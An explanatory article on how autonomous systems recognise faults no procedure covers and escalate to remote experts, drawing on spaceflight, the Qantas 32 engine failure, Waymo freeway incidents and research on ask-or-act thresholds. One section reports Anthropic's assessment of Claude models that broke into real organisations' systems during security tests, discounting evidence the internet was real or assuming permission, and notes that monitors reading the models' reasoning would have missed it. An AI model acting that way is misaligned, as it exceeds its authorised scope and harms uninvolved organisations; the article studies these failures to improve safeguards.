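# When an autonomous system meets a fault no procedure covers: calling on remote human experts

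## What escalation to a remote expert involves

Escalation means passing a problem, or the decision about it, to someone with more knowledge or authority. Operators of autonomous systems, such as spacecraft, driverless cars and AI agents that run software, depend on it for faults their prepared instructions do not cover. The expert is often far away, sees only the data the system sends, and replies late. Until the reply arrives, the system has to avoid making things worse. There are detailed records of such requests from spaceflight, and one request from 2015 includes most parts of an escalation.

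On 4 July 2015 New Horizons, a NASA probe, was ten days from Pluto when its main computer overloaded. Two days later the project manager, Glen Fountain, explained that the computer had been compressing stored data while writing the flyby commands into memory, and the processor could not do both (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*). Onboard software switched to the backup computer, put the probe into a protective "safe mode" and began sending data to help engineers find the cause. Controllers in Maryland lost the signal at 1:54 p.m. and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*. Each message took about four and a half hours to travel one way, and the flyby commands had to start running within three days.

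Here the system is the probe, and the remote experts are the engineers in Maryland, who have relevant knowledge but can reach the system only through a communication link. NASA's Deep Space Network was the intermediary, meaning a person or program that relays information between them. Its antenna stations in California, Spain and Australia take turns as the Earth rotates. An intermediary can have faults of its own. When the signal vanished, the mission operations manager, Alice Bowman, had the Australian station check its configuration before anyone assumed the probe was at fault, because nine times out of ten a lost signal is a ground station problem. She recalls this in Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an excerpt from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon.

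Other fields have the same parties under different names. Operators of driverless cars use the term "remote assistance" when a human advises a vehicle from a distance while the vehicle keeps driving itself. For an AI agent that maintains a company's servers, the intermediary may be a ticketing program and the expert may be an on-call engineer.

### When permission is enough

An anomaly is behaviour of a system or its surroundings that its operators did not expect. Many anomalies already have a written procedure, which is a set of steps prepared for a foreseen situation, such as a pilot's checklist, a runbook for a computer service or a programmed response in a spacecraft. If the fault is known and the procedure works, nobody needs to think hard. For example, when New Horizons switched to its backup computer, Brian Bauer, who had coded the recovery routine, predicted that the probe would resume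 radio contact within 60 to 90 minutes, and it did.

A system may still escalate a fault of this kind, but only to get permission to proceed. Astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) often pause partway through a procedure and wait for approval from the ground before they continue (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*). A yes or no is enough, and a system's operators could even give the yes in advance by writing it into the software.

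Sometimes the fault is known but the procedure fails. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Apollo 13, whose crew had to retreat from their damaged main craft into the lunar module. Controllers believed that a fuel cell in the main craft had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, but the normal procedure for transferring the data took about 20 minutes. The steps were sound but took too long, so controllers rewrote them on the spot and told the crew which ones to omit. On the ISS in 2013, controllers restarted a cooling pump according to the procedure, but the loop stayed too cold. Permission to continue with the written steps would not have helped in either case. Shortening a procedure safely takes someone who knows what each step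 is for, which the procedure rarely records.

An anomaly is novel when no existing procedure covers it, or when the procedures conflict or fail, so even a known fault becomes novel once its procedure stops working. New Horizons faced a novel anomaly after it automatically switched to its backup computer. The reboot had erased the flyby commands from the main computer. To use them again, the team had to return the probe to the main computer, which nobody had ever done in flight, so the engineers wrote the commands for the switch and tested them on a simulator first. NASA later concluded that the cause was a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence, not a hardware or software fault. Checking each component on its own would presumably have found nothing.

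Buckland and colleagues divide the response to any anomaly into four steps: detecting the event, diagnosing it, deciding on an intervention and carrying it out. Permission belongs to the third step, but a novel anomaly leaves a gap at the second, so the expert has to help with the diagnosis before there is a sound proposal to approve. *How Can 4 Astronauts Do the Jobs of 80 Experts?*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, lists four things that make this diagnosis hard: incomplete information at the outset, causes that nobody yet understands, time pressure and limited resources. Engineers work through these difficulties by repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses. If an AI agent that meets such a fault asks only for permission to proceed, it shifts responsibility to the expert without getting help with the diagnosis.

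Faults that the designers did not foresee will still need somebody's judgement, however many procedures are written and however thorough the testing. Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023), in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, accept that better testing may lower the rate of anomalies and that sturdier design may reduce their effects. But both measures address only failure modes that the designers already know about.

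### Response time and time to harm

Response time is the time from sending a request to having usable advice. It includes the link delay (the time a message spends travelling), any wait in a queue, the time the expert needs to get oriented and diagnose the fault, and the reply. Time to harm is how long the anomaly would take to cause serious damage if nobody did anything. The table gives both for New Horizons, with hours calculated from the published clock times and a one-way link delay of four and a half hours.

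| Hours after the overload | At the probe | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main computer overloads and the signal stops | Earlier signals are still arriving |
| 1½ | Backup computer transmits from safe mode; response time starts | No sign of trouble yet |
| 4½ | Waiting | Controllers see the signal vanish |
| 6 | Waiting | Signal returns and diagnosis begins |
| 18 | Waiting | Engineers send the first commands |
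| 22½ | First commands arrive; response time ends | Waiting for confirmation |
| 27 | Normal communications restored | Confirmation arrives |
| 70 | Flyby commands due to start; time to harm runs out | |

The probe had already been transmitting from its backup computer for about three hours by the time anyone on Earth noticed a problem. The response took roughly 21 hours, nine of which were link delay. The team spent the other twelve working on the problem, even though no other requests came first and the whole team had dropped its holiday plans. Eliminating the link delay, if that were possible, would have cut the wait by less than half.

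Those first commands only restored normal communications, which raised the data rate about a hundredfold. The repair needed two more exchanges, one to return the probe to its main computer and one to reload the flyby files. The team had calculated that the schedule allowed exactly three exchanges, and the team finished with four hours to spare.

A slower response also means that the advice is based on older information. Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*, describe a hypothetical fault on a crewed ship near Mars. The data take 20 minutes to reach Earth, experts work on the problem for 15, and the answer takes 20 to return, so the crew receives advice based on data that are 55 minutes old. New Horizons could use advice based on much older data because almost nothing on board changed while it waited.

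A holding state is a condition, meant to be safe, in which a system waits for help. Examples are a parked car and a spacecraft's safe mode, in which New Horizons pointed its antenna at Earth and awaited instructions, according to Science News. Because of its time in safe mode, New Horizons missed 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of its close approach, though its main scientific goals required none of them. Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*, warn that a crew far from Earth will not always be able to make the vehicle safe and then wait for help from the ground.

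Designers can partly control the time to harm. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, explains that the team expected to need about four days to recover from a new kind of fault. Most of the required observations began three days before closest approach, so the team started the flyby commands seven days before, to leave time for repair even if an unfamiliar fault occurred late. The 70 hours in the table are the time that remained until those commands started. The mission's essential science would have been at risk only about four days after that. Similarly, if oxygen is leaking on the ISS, an expected supply ship gives engineers more time to choose a remedy.

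There was no such margin during the flyby, when a nine-hour round trip would have used up the hours that mattered. For that period the designers gave the probe a fallback action, which a system takes by itself if no answer comes by a set deadline. In this "encounter mode" the deadline was effectively zero, so after a fault the software would restart and rejoin the command sequence without consulting anyone. This took about seven minutes, and the planners had duplicated each top-priority observation so that they would not lose the data during a restart. A system with more time can ask first and use the fallback only if no answer comes, provided that the deadline leaves enough time for the fallback to finish before harm occurs.

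Waiting for a remote expert can succeed only if the total response time, across every exchange the repair needs, is shorter than the time before the fault causes harm. Otherwise the outcome depends on the fallback action, and therefore on what the designers anticipated.

### How often such faults occur

The best counts come from crewed spaceflight, nearly all of them from one overlapping group of researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and San José State University. The group searched NASA's database of "items for investigation" for high-priority items on the ISS. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022) lists 67 for 2002 to 2019, and *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) lists 68 for 2001 to 2019. From these the researchers picked out 33 incidents, about 1.7 a year,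 that occurred in the vehicle itself and were unanticipated, urgent and of unknown origin.

The rate fell steeply over time. In the station's first six years, which engineers call the burn-in period, such incidents happened three or four times a year. That accounts for roughly 18 to 24 of the 33 and leaves about one a year for the period after. Valinia and colleagues conclude that a Mars mission of two or three years would take place entirely within its equipment's burn-in period.

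The figure of 33 depends on what counts as "urgent". *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, reports an earlier count by largely the same people that found only 18 incidents needing urgent diagnosis among the same 67 items. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). For a seven-month flight to Mars, the rate of 1.7 a year gives 63 percent, in line with Valinia and colleagues' conclusion that the likelihood exceeds 50 percent. The earlier count implies one incident a year, which gives 44 percent, while a burn-in rate of 3.5 a year gives 87 percent. It would be safer to estimate one or two such faults a year on a mature station, and more on a new one, than to rely on a figure as precise as 1.7.

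For Apollo, the researchers used the official mission reports, which list 362 anomalies over 11 crewed flights. They classed 35 as problems requiring urgent diagnosis, about three per flight or one anomaly in ten. According to slides with the same title as the paper (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022), they selected these using a list of significant incidents from NASA's safety office in Houston and the judgement of subject experts. On 10 of the 11 flights, the crew relied heavily on mission control in real time for at least one significant anomaly.

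Alarms are much more frequent than novel anomalies. The ISS averages 29 "Class 2" alarms a year, each of which calls for immediate action by the crew or the ground. A single fault can set off many alarms, so one cannot infer that one alarm in seventeen signals a novel anomaly. The cooling failure of 2013, for example, produced more than 30 alarms of various kinds in half an hour.

### From human crews to AI agents

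Most of these records, like most of the evidence on escalation, concern human crews asking other humans for help. On the ISS, the crew often did not have to ask, because dozens of specialists on the ground watch the station's data around the clock. The astronauts typically cannot see those data, so the specialists tend to notice a fault first. An AI agent working out of sight of its supervisors has to recognise by itself that something is wrong.

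Delay, partial information and queues should also apply to AI agents with little change. They result from distance, the capacity of the link and the number of available experts, none of which depends on who is waiting for help.

A trained astronaut who is baffled usually knows it and can say so. Whether an AI agent can do the same depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, and we can't learn that from experience with astronauts. Fatigue still affects the people who answer the agent's call for help, though not the software itself. During the New Horizons recovery, some of the engineers slept two or three hours a day.

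An agent may take hundreds of actions while a human reads its first message, so a mistaken agent that keeps acting can shorten the time left before harm occurs. The same speed would also let an agent test several explanations before asking for help, and so send the expert a better question.

Spaceflight experience is least useful for planning around identical copies of an agent. Four astronauts have different backgrounds and make different mistakes, but a thousand agents running the same model probably share the same blind spots, so an agent that consulted another copy would not get an independent opinion. One unfamiliar input could also stop all of them within minutes and send a thousand requests to the same few experts. Forecasts built from the ISS rates in the way shown above are of little use here because they treat faults as independent events.

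## Recognising that no procedure fits

Before a system can ask for help with a novel anomaly, it has to notice that its procedures do not fit. Any of these signs suggests that they don't:

- A precondition does not hold. A procedure for moving fuel between tanks, for instance, assumes that the tanks and pipes are intact.
- A step does not have its expected effect, as when a valve stays open after a command to close.
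- Several procedures apply at once and call for incompatible actions.
- The readings match no known fault, or match one only if some of them are wrong.

A broken sensor can produce each of these signs, so they are reasons to check further but not proof. The crew of an Australian airliner saw versions of all four in 2010.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board left Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in the inner engine on the left wing. Fragments went through a fuel tank and cut about 650 wires, which disabled or weakened parts of the hydraulics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), reconstructs what the crew did next.

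The A380's monitoring system, ECAM, displays a procedure for each fault it detects, most urgent first. Pilots finish one procedure before they start the next, unless a more urgent one interrupts. The first message concerned an overheating turbine, and the procedure was to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that time a fire warning appeared for a second or two and vanished, and the 30 seconds began again. The crew then shut the engine down. Warnings kept arriving, and Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* repeats a count of more than 50 from other reports.

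The crew then fired one of the engine's two extinguisher bottles but got no confirmation that it had discharged. They tried it again, then tried the second bottle twice, still without confirmation. They could not tell from the cockpit whether the bottles had failed or only the signal that reports a discharge, and they continued the procedure without settling the question. The damage had in fact disabled one of the two bottles.

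About nine minutes after the burst, the pilots noticed a warning about the "Yellow" hydraulic system. The engines on the undamaged right wing power that system, so the warning made no sense to the pilots, and they began to suspect ECAM itself. They compared the readings on the engine and hydraulic display pages and talked the problem over for some time. They decided that ECAM was probably working and went back to its list. Airbus later confirmed that every message had matched a real condition of the aircraft.

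The crew believed the fuel system warnings but came to distrust the procedures for them. They had started one fuel transfer as part of the engine failure procedure. Later, with fuel escaping from the left wing and several more fuel messages on the display, they decided against any further transfer because they could not be sure that the system was intact. An accurate warning can therefore come with a procedure that does not fit. The crew also had information from outside ECAM, because the second officer had walked into the cabin and looked at the wing.

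The crew had asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes to deal with the messages, but needed about 50. The software for calculating the landing distance then displayed "no result", because it had added a safety margin for each of nine failed systems and arrived at a distance longer than the runway. When the pilots replaced the maximum landing weight with the aircraft's actual weight, 41 tonnes higher, the software calculated that the aircraft could land with 100 metres to spare. A heavier aircraft should need more runway, so the first result reflected the calculation method rather than what the aircraft could do. The ATSB later judged the method overly conservative for multiple failures. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

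During the flight, the airline messaged the crew that it was receiving multiple failure reports, but they had time only to acknowledge the message. On the ground, the outer left engine kept running after the pilots switched it off, and the fire button had no effect. Some of the pilots phoned the airline, whose engineers suggested trying circuit breakers and fuel valves, but these did not work either. The airport's fire service had no procedure for an engine that would not stop, and drowned it in foam about three hours after landing.

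The ATSB concluded that the crew had worked as a competent team and followed standard procedures. They followed most of the checklists, departing from one only after identifying an assumption in it that might be false, and they tested their doubts about ECAM before acting on them. But the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten this part of the flight, so the crew's reasons come from their later recollection.

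### Predicting the effect of each step

The pilots knew from training what each step should do. A machine needs the expected effect in explicit form, and can then run this check:

1. Before acting, compare the procedure's preconditions with current readings. Record what the step should change, by how much and by when.
2. Carry out the step and read the result, if possible from a second sensor that does not depend on the first.
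3. If the result matches the prediction, continue.
4. If it does not, run a test that would come out one way for a faulty sensor and another way for a faulty system.
5. If the mismatch remains, stop the procedure and treat the anomaly as novel.

*Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, by Wu, Parisi and colleagues, describes how controllers did much the same during the ISS cooling failure of 2013. Temperature data suggested a valve was open when it should have been closed. After restarting the pump, the controllers commanded the valve through its whole range and compared its position with each command. The valve was far out of position, and no command could correct it. They tried other ways to warm the loop, failed, and decided to have astronauts replace the pump module.

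Apollo 14 illustrates the fourth step. About four hours before the Moon landing, controllers noticed that an abort command was set in the lunar module's computer, which would have cut the descent short. The crew reset it, but it came back. Controllers then asked the crew to tap the panel around the abort button, which cleared the command. Tapping should not affect a software fault, so this suggested there was loose metal in the switch.

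The system has to record its prediction before it acts because almost any result can be explained away afterwards. It also needs a margin for ordinary noise. Suppose it compares 1,000 readings a day with its predictions, and the noise follows a bell curve. If it stops whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations off, noise alone will stop it about three times a day. With a limit of four standard deviations, that happens about once in 16 days, but the system will also ignore larger deviations caused by real faults.

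### How mission control makes sense of an unknown fault

Wu and colleagues reconstructed the responses to the cooling failure and five faults on Apollo missions. They sorted each step using the Cynefin framework, which David Snowden created in 1999 to help decision makers judge what kind of problem they face. The framework has four main domains and a central one for cases where nobody knows which of the four applies.

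| Domain | Knowledge of the cause | What controllers do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Known, with an established response | Match the fault to a procedure | Replacing the station's pump module |
| Complicated | Experts can work it out by analysis | Narrow down the likely causes | Drawing up a fault tree |
| Complex | No visible pattern yet | Probe the system to get data | Moving the valve through its range |
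| Chaotic | Unknowable until the situation settles | Make the vehicle safe | Shutting down equipment that might overheat |

When engineers have foreseen a fault, controllers can make the vehicle safe and then go straight to the written procedure. Even then, as Wu and colleagues point out, the prepared response may be wrong if the cause is not the one its designers had in mind. With the unforeseen faults, controllers more often returned to earlier steps. On Apollo 14, they had already traced the fault to the switch, and programmers were writing a way to make the computer ignore it. But the lunar module crashed several times in simulations of the new procedure, so the team had to look for errors.

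Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute after launch, and the alarms on board indicated a complete loss of electrical power. Controllers assumed that the power system had malfunctioned. A few minutes later, one of them recognised the pattern of jumbled numbers on his screen, which he had happened to see in an earlier test. The fault was in the equipment that processes sensor signals, and switching it to another power source brought the readings back. The fault had looked catastrophic and unfamiliar, but it had a simple remedy that only one person in the room knew.

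The framework does less to help a crew or a machine during a fault. The researchers sorted the steps decades later, knowing the outcome, and they concede that some steps could belong in more than one domain. Using the framework live also requires a person to recognise which domain they are in, which is the original difficulty. Still, a system can detect one of the patterns by itself. If it keeps returning from carrying out a procedure to diagnosing the fault, the procedure probably does not fit.

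### Machine methods and their blind spots

Engineers commonly run a model of the equipment alongside the equipment itself. They call the difference between a sensor reading and the model's prediction a residual, and a large residual indicates a fault even if nobody has seen that fault before. But the model may be wrong about conditions its builders never studied. In the Qantas engine, a fire separated the turbine disc from its shaft, and the engine then behaved differently from the manufacturer's modelling, with the disc speeding up until it burst.

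Within about a month, Rolls-Royce had added protective software to every engine of that type. The software arms when the temperature of the turbine's cooling air changes rapidly, and shuts the engine down if the compressor then slows abnormally fast. This should catch a repeat of the same failure, but an unforeseen failure with a different signature would not trigger it.

Systems that learn from examples need a different check, because they have no explicit model of the equipment. Designers can program the system to measure how far a new input lies from its training data and raise an alarm when the distance is large. The result depends on which features are measured. A system that compares overall appearance may raise an alarm at a road covered in fallen blossom, which is safe to drive on, and miss a closed road that differs from an open one only by a single sign.

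A third method is to train several models separately and compare their outputs. The models tend to agree on familiar inputs, because the training data constrain their outputs there, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. But models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

None of these methods deals well with a novel case that resembles a familiar one. For example, suppose a diagnostic program can diagnose only two faults, A and B, and starts by treating them as equally likely. A novel fault then produces readings that would occur in one in a million cases of A and one in a billion cases of B. Both explanations are poor, but the program only compares them with each other. The readings are a thousand times more likely under A, so it reports A with 99.9 percent confidence. Many image classifiers have the same defect, because they divide 100 percent of the probability among the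 categories they were trained on.

The designers could add a third option, "something else". If they give it a starting probability of 1 percent and assume that an unknown fault would produce such readings in one case in 10,000, its probability rises to 67 percent and the program can call for help. Both numbers are guesses, since nobody has data on faults that have never happened. This method also fails when the new fault closely resembles a known one. If the readings would occur in one in a hundred cases of A, the probability of "something else" drops to 0.02 percent, and the program will apply the procedure for A with high confidence.

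### Driverless cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to stop using freeways twice in 2026 because its cars drove into construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the federal regulator that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". It suspended freeway service on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles.

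The problem recurred after freeway service resumed. Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Barmann's *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (2026) reports that another car could not recognise a highway patrol blockade on Interstate 280, though nobody was hurt. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the repeated entries an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite Waymo's corrective steps in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

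A closed ramp is a clear case of a failed precondition, since any route along it assumes it is open. The closure sign should have triggered a stop before the car entered. But a car that does not recognise the sign detects no contradiction, and to its software the ramp probably looked much like the open ramps it had used many times. A second check should therefore not depend on reading signs. The car could predict what an open freeway looks like, with traffic moving in its lanes and no workers or parked machinery, and slow down or request remote assistance when several of those predictions fail together. The strongest cue on Interstate 280 was probably that patrol cars were holding back all the other traffic.

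The three cars on Route 101 also support the earlier point about identical copies, since they presumably ran the same software and made the same mistake in the same place. If they arrived some minutes apart, a person or program at Waymo that noticed the first entry could have closed that stretch of road to the fleet before the others reached it.

### Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

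The Waymo cars missed the evidence, but in four incidents at the AI company Anthropic, the models had the evidence and discounted it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes how its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its first account, in July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins largely to the models' mistaken belief that everything was simulated. The September assessment concludes that their reasoning was biased towards that belief.

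The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. By its thirtieth action, out of nearly 1,900, it had reached the internet, which was supposed to be unavailable. This meant a stated condition of the task was false, and that alone should have made it stop and ask. About 50 actions later, it remarked that its surroundings seemed real and that, if they were, its plan would be unacceptable. In the same step, it decided that they were probably simulated and carried on.

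Anthropic then tested whether the model could read the evidence correctly. Researchers showed separate instances of the same model each output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent. The gap arises partly because nobody asked the question during the incident. But the researchers also replayed the incident, pausing at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. That share later fell to nearly zero, while evidence that the systems were real kept growing.

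This qualifies the earlier claim that a second copy of an agent cannot give an independent opinion. A copy has the same gaps in its knowledge, but it has not spent hours pursuing the same plan, so it can catch an error that comes from the context. Anthropic also tried monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed this incident because they also accepted that reasoning. A checker should therefore probably get the raw outputs without the agent's explanation. It would also need to raise few false alarms on systems that really are simulated.

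Noticing the evidence was not enough to stop the model. When the researchers edited one moment of the transcript to make the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 said they might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet reliably kept it from the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays. Reminders of the task's limits quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. Operators would do better to put the stopping rule in software outside the model, so that a failed precondition halts the work however the model interprets it.

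The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely went wrong at different points. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated the attack as permitted because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The situation again looked familiar, and the trigger should have been the question of whether anyone had given permission. When researchers added hints that nobody had given it, the model went ahead much less often.

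A test environment shut down an unnamed research model's target machine on schedule, which made the model's task impossible. No instruction covered what to do next. The model searched for the target, decided after long deliberation that the internet was a replica, and broke into unrelated systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That was partly luck, since it stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point.

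The researchers then added to this model's instructions a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and a promise that using it with a valid reason would carry no penalty. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, it gave up the task within four turns every time. In replays that started later, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

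## Training AI agents to ask for help

An agent that notices a problem may still not ask about it, as the Anthropic incidents show. An agent can also ask too often. If it asks about everything, it saves its supervisors no work, and they soon stop reading its questions carefully. Most recent research on when to ask concerns language models, and much of it starts from a simple comparison between the drawbacks of asking and those of not asking.

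### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose an agent has a proposed action that is right with probability *p*. A wrong action costs *E*, and asking costs *A*, which is mostly the expert's time. Leaving aside the effect of delay, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *E* > *A*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *A*/*E*.

If the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for asking, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95 percent. At 90 percent confidence, acting has an expected penalty of 10, twice the penalty for asking. At 97 percent, the expected penalty is 3, so the agent should act.

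This version assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert is right with probability *q*, asking still carries an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *E* from errors, and the threshold falls to *q* − *A*/*E*. For an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold is 85 percent instead of 95. *q* may be much lower for a novel anomaly, because the expert has not seen the fault before either.

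The agent has to apply the rule to its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. An agent that is overconfident by 10 points asks only when its true chance of being right is below 85 percent, so it wrongly acts on everything between 85 and 95. At a true chance of 86 percent, acting costs 14 on average, while asking costs 5. An agent that is underconfident by 6 points asks about everything, because its estimate never rises above 94 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

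Overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence, though. With these values, a needless question loses at most 5, while failing to ask can lose up to 95. When errors do far more harm than questions, designers should prefer some underconfidence, as long as people still read the questions.

For the rule to be useful, the agent must be calibrated and must also distinguish its good proposals from its bad ones. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence in every decision, and is right 80 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but it always asks for help if the threshold is 95 percent and never asks if the threshold is 75 percent.

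### How eight models made the choice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

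In most runs, the prompt included a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers could then compare how often a model escalated at different levels of accuracy.

Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they switched from escalating to acting at very different points. GPT-5-mini escalated half its decisions at an accuracy of 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81 percent against 56 for the smaller one. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100 percent, which implies that they would escalate most decisions even with a perfect hint. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But an operator who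 replaced one model with another from the same family could get far more or far fewer questions without changing any instructions.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The inferred confidence was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred confidence of 80 percent and an accuracy of 78 percent. But its inferred confidence was 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments. The method is indirect, since anything else that makes a model more cautious without a hint will also look like low confidence.

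To see whether instructions could correct the thresholds, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which made the correct threshold 75 percent. They included the accuracy hint in every prompt and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the 75 percent threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
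|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs did not help either, because Qwen's predictions improved but it escalated less.

Further training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98 to 100 percent of cases, even on the film task, which the training had left out. Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84 percent overall, and to between 48 and 68 percent at the four-to-one cost ratio. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, usually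 between 75 and 85 percent.

So the training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. That makes the training less useful for novel anomalies, because nobody has a record of similar cases from which to calculate a hint.

### Updating the estimate during the work

An agent often learns more about its chances of success as it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a method in which a small "junior" model keeps a running estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and hands the task to a stronger model when the estimate falls too low. Because the helper is a model rather than a human, help is quick and mainly requires extra computation.

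The estimate starts at the junior model's usual success rate and changes with each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. Software measures how uncertain the model was about the token, then looks up how common that degree of uncertainty was in past right answers and in past wrong ones. If the junior model usually succeeds 60 percent of the time, the odds start at 3 to 2. A token with a degree of uncertainty twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones halves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. A second such token lowers the estimate to 27 percent. The calculation treats each token as independent evidence, although the tokens are not quite independent.

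When the answer is complete, the threshold is the same *q* − *A*/*E* as before. In Shaikh's simulation, the senior model was right 90 percent of the time and the penalty for a handover was 15 percent of the penalty for an error, so the final threshold was 75 percent. Before the answer was complete, the junior could also write another token and reassess. The penalty for doing so was so small that the best threshold stayed between 2 and 8 percent until the end, and the junior handed over early only when its answer was very unlikely to be right. If the penalty for each token is large, the best threshold can start high.

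In the simulation, this changing threshold got 96.0 percent of answers right and handed over 40 percent of tasks. A rule that ignored the value of further evidence handed over 62 percent of tasks at the first token, cost more, and got 93.4 percent of answers right.

Shaikh's test on real models used a constant threshold, so there is no evidence yet that the changing threshold helps outside a simulation. The junior model alone solved 62.3 percent of 257 programming tasks, the senior alone 80.9 percent, and the two together 74.7 percent. The senior took over on 37 percent of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through the answer. This approach was roughly as accurate as letting the junior finish before deciding whether to hand over, and used about 30 percent fewer tokens. That figure counts tokens from both models equally, though each token takes more computation on the larger senior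 model.

The running estimate separated successes from failures no better than chance near the start of an answer, and it was still far from reliable at the end. The senior model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior model got wrong, which is a reason to keep a human available above it.

Confident wrong answers are the most dangerous. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the failures in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47 to 37 percent, so the junior asked for less help when it needed more. A better threshold cannot fix this. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and asking have the same expected loss, the loss from a bad estimate is at most the penalty for an error times the estimate's average deviation from the best possible one. If the penalty is 100 and the estimate is off by 10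 percentage points on average, the loss is at most 10 per decision.

### A guarantee for agents that can ask a mentor

Trial and error is a poor way to learn which actions cause irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that under certain conditions an agent can learn from a mentor instead. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Because these chances multiply, an agent with a 99.9 percent chance of safety at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

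The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. The proof compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance *d* apart, copying the action adds at most *L* × *d* to the risk, where *L* is a constant.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples.
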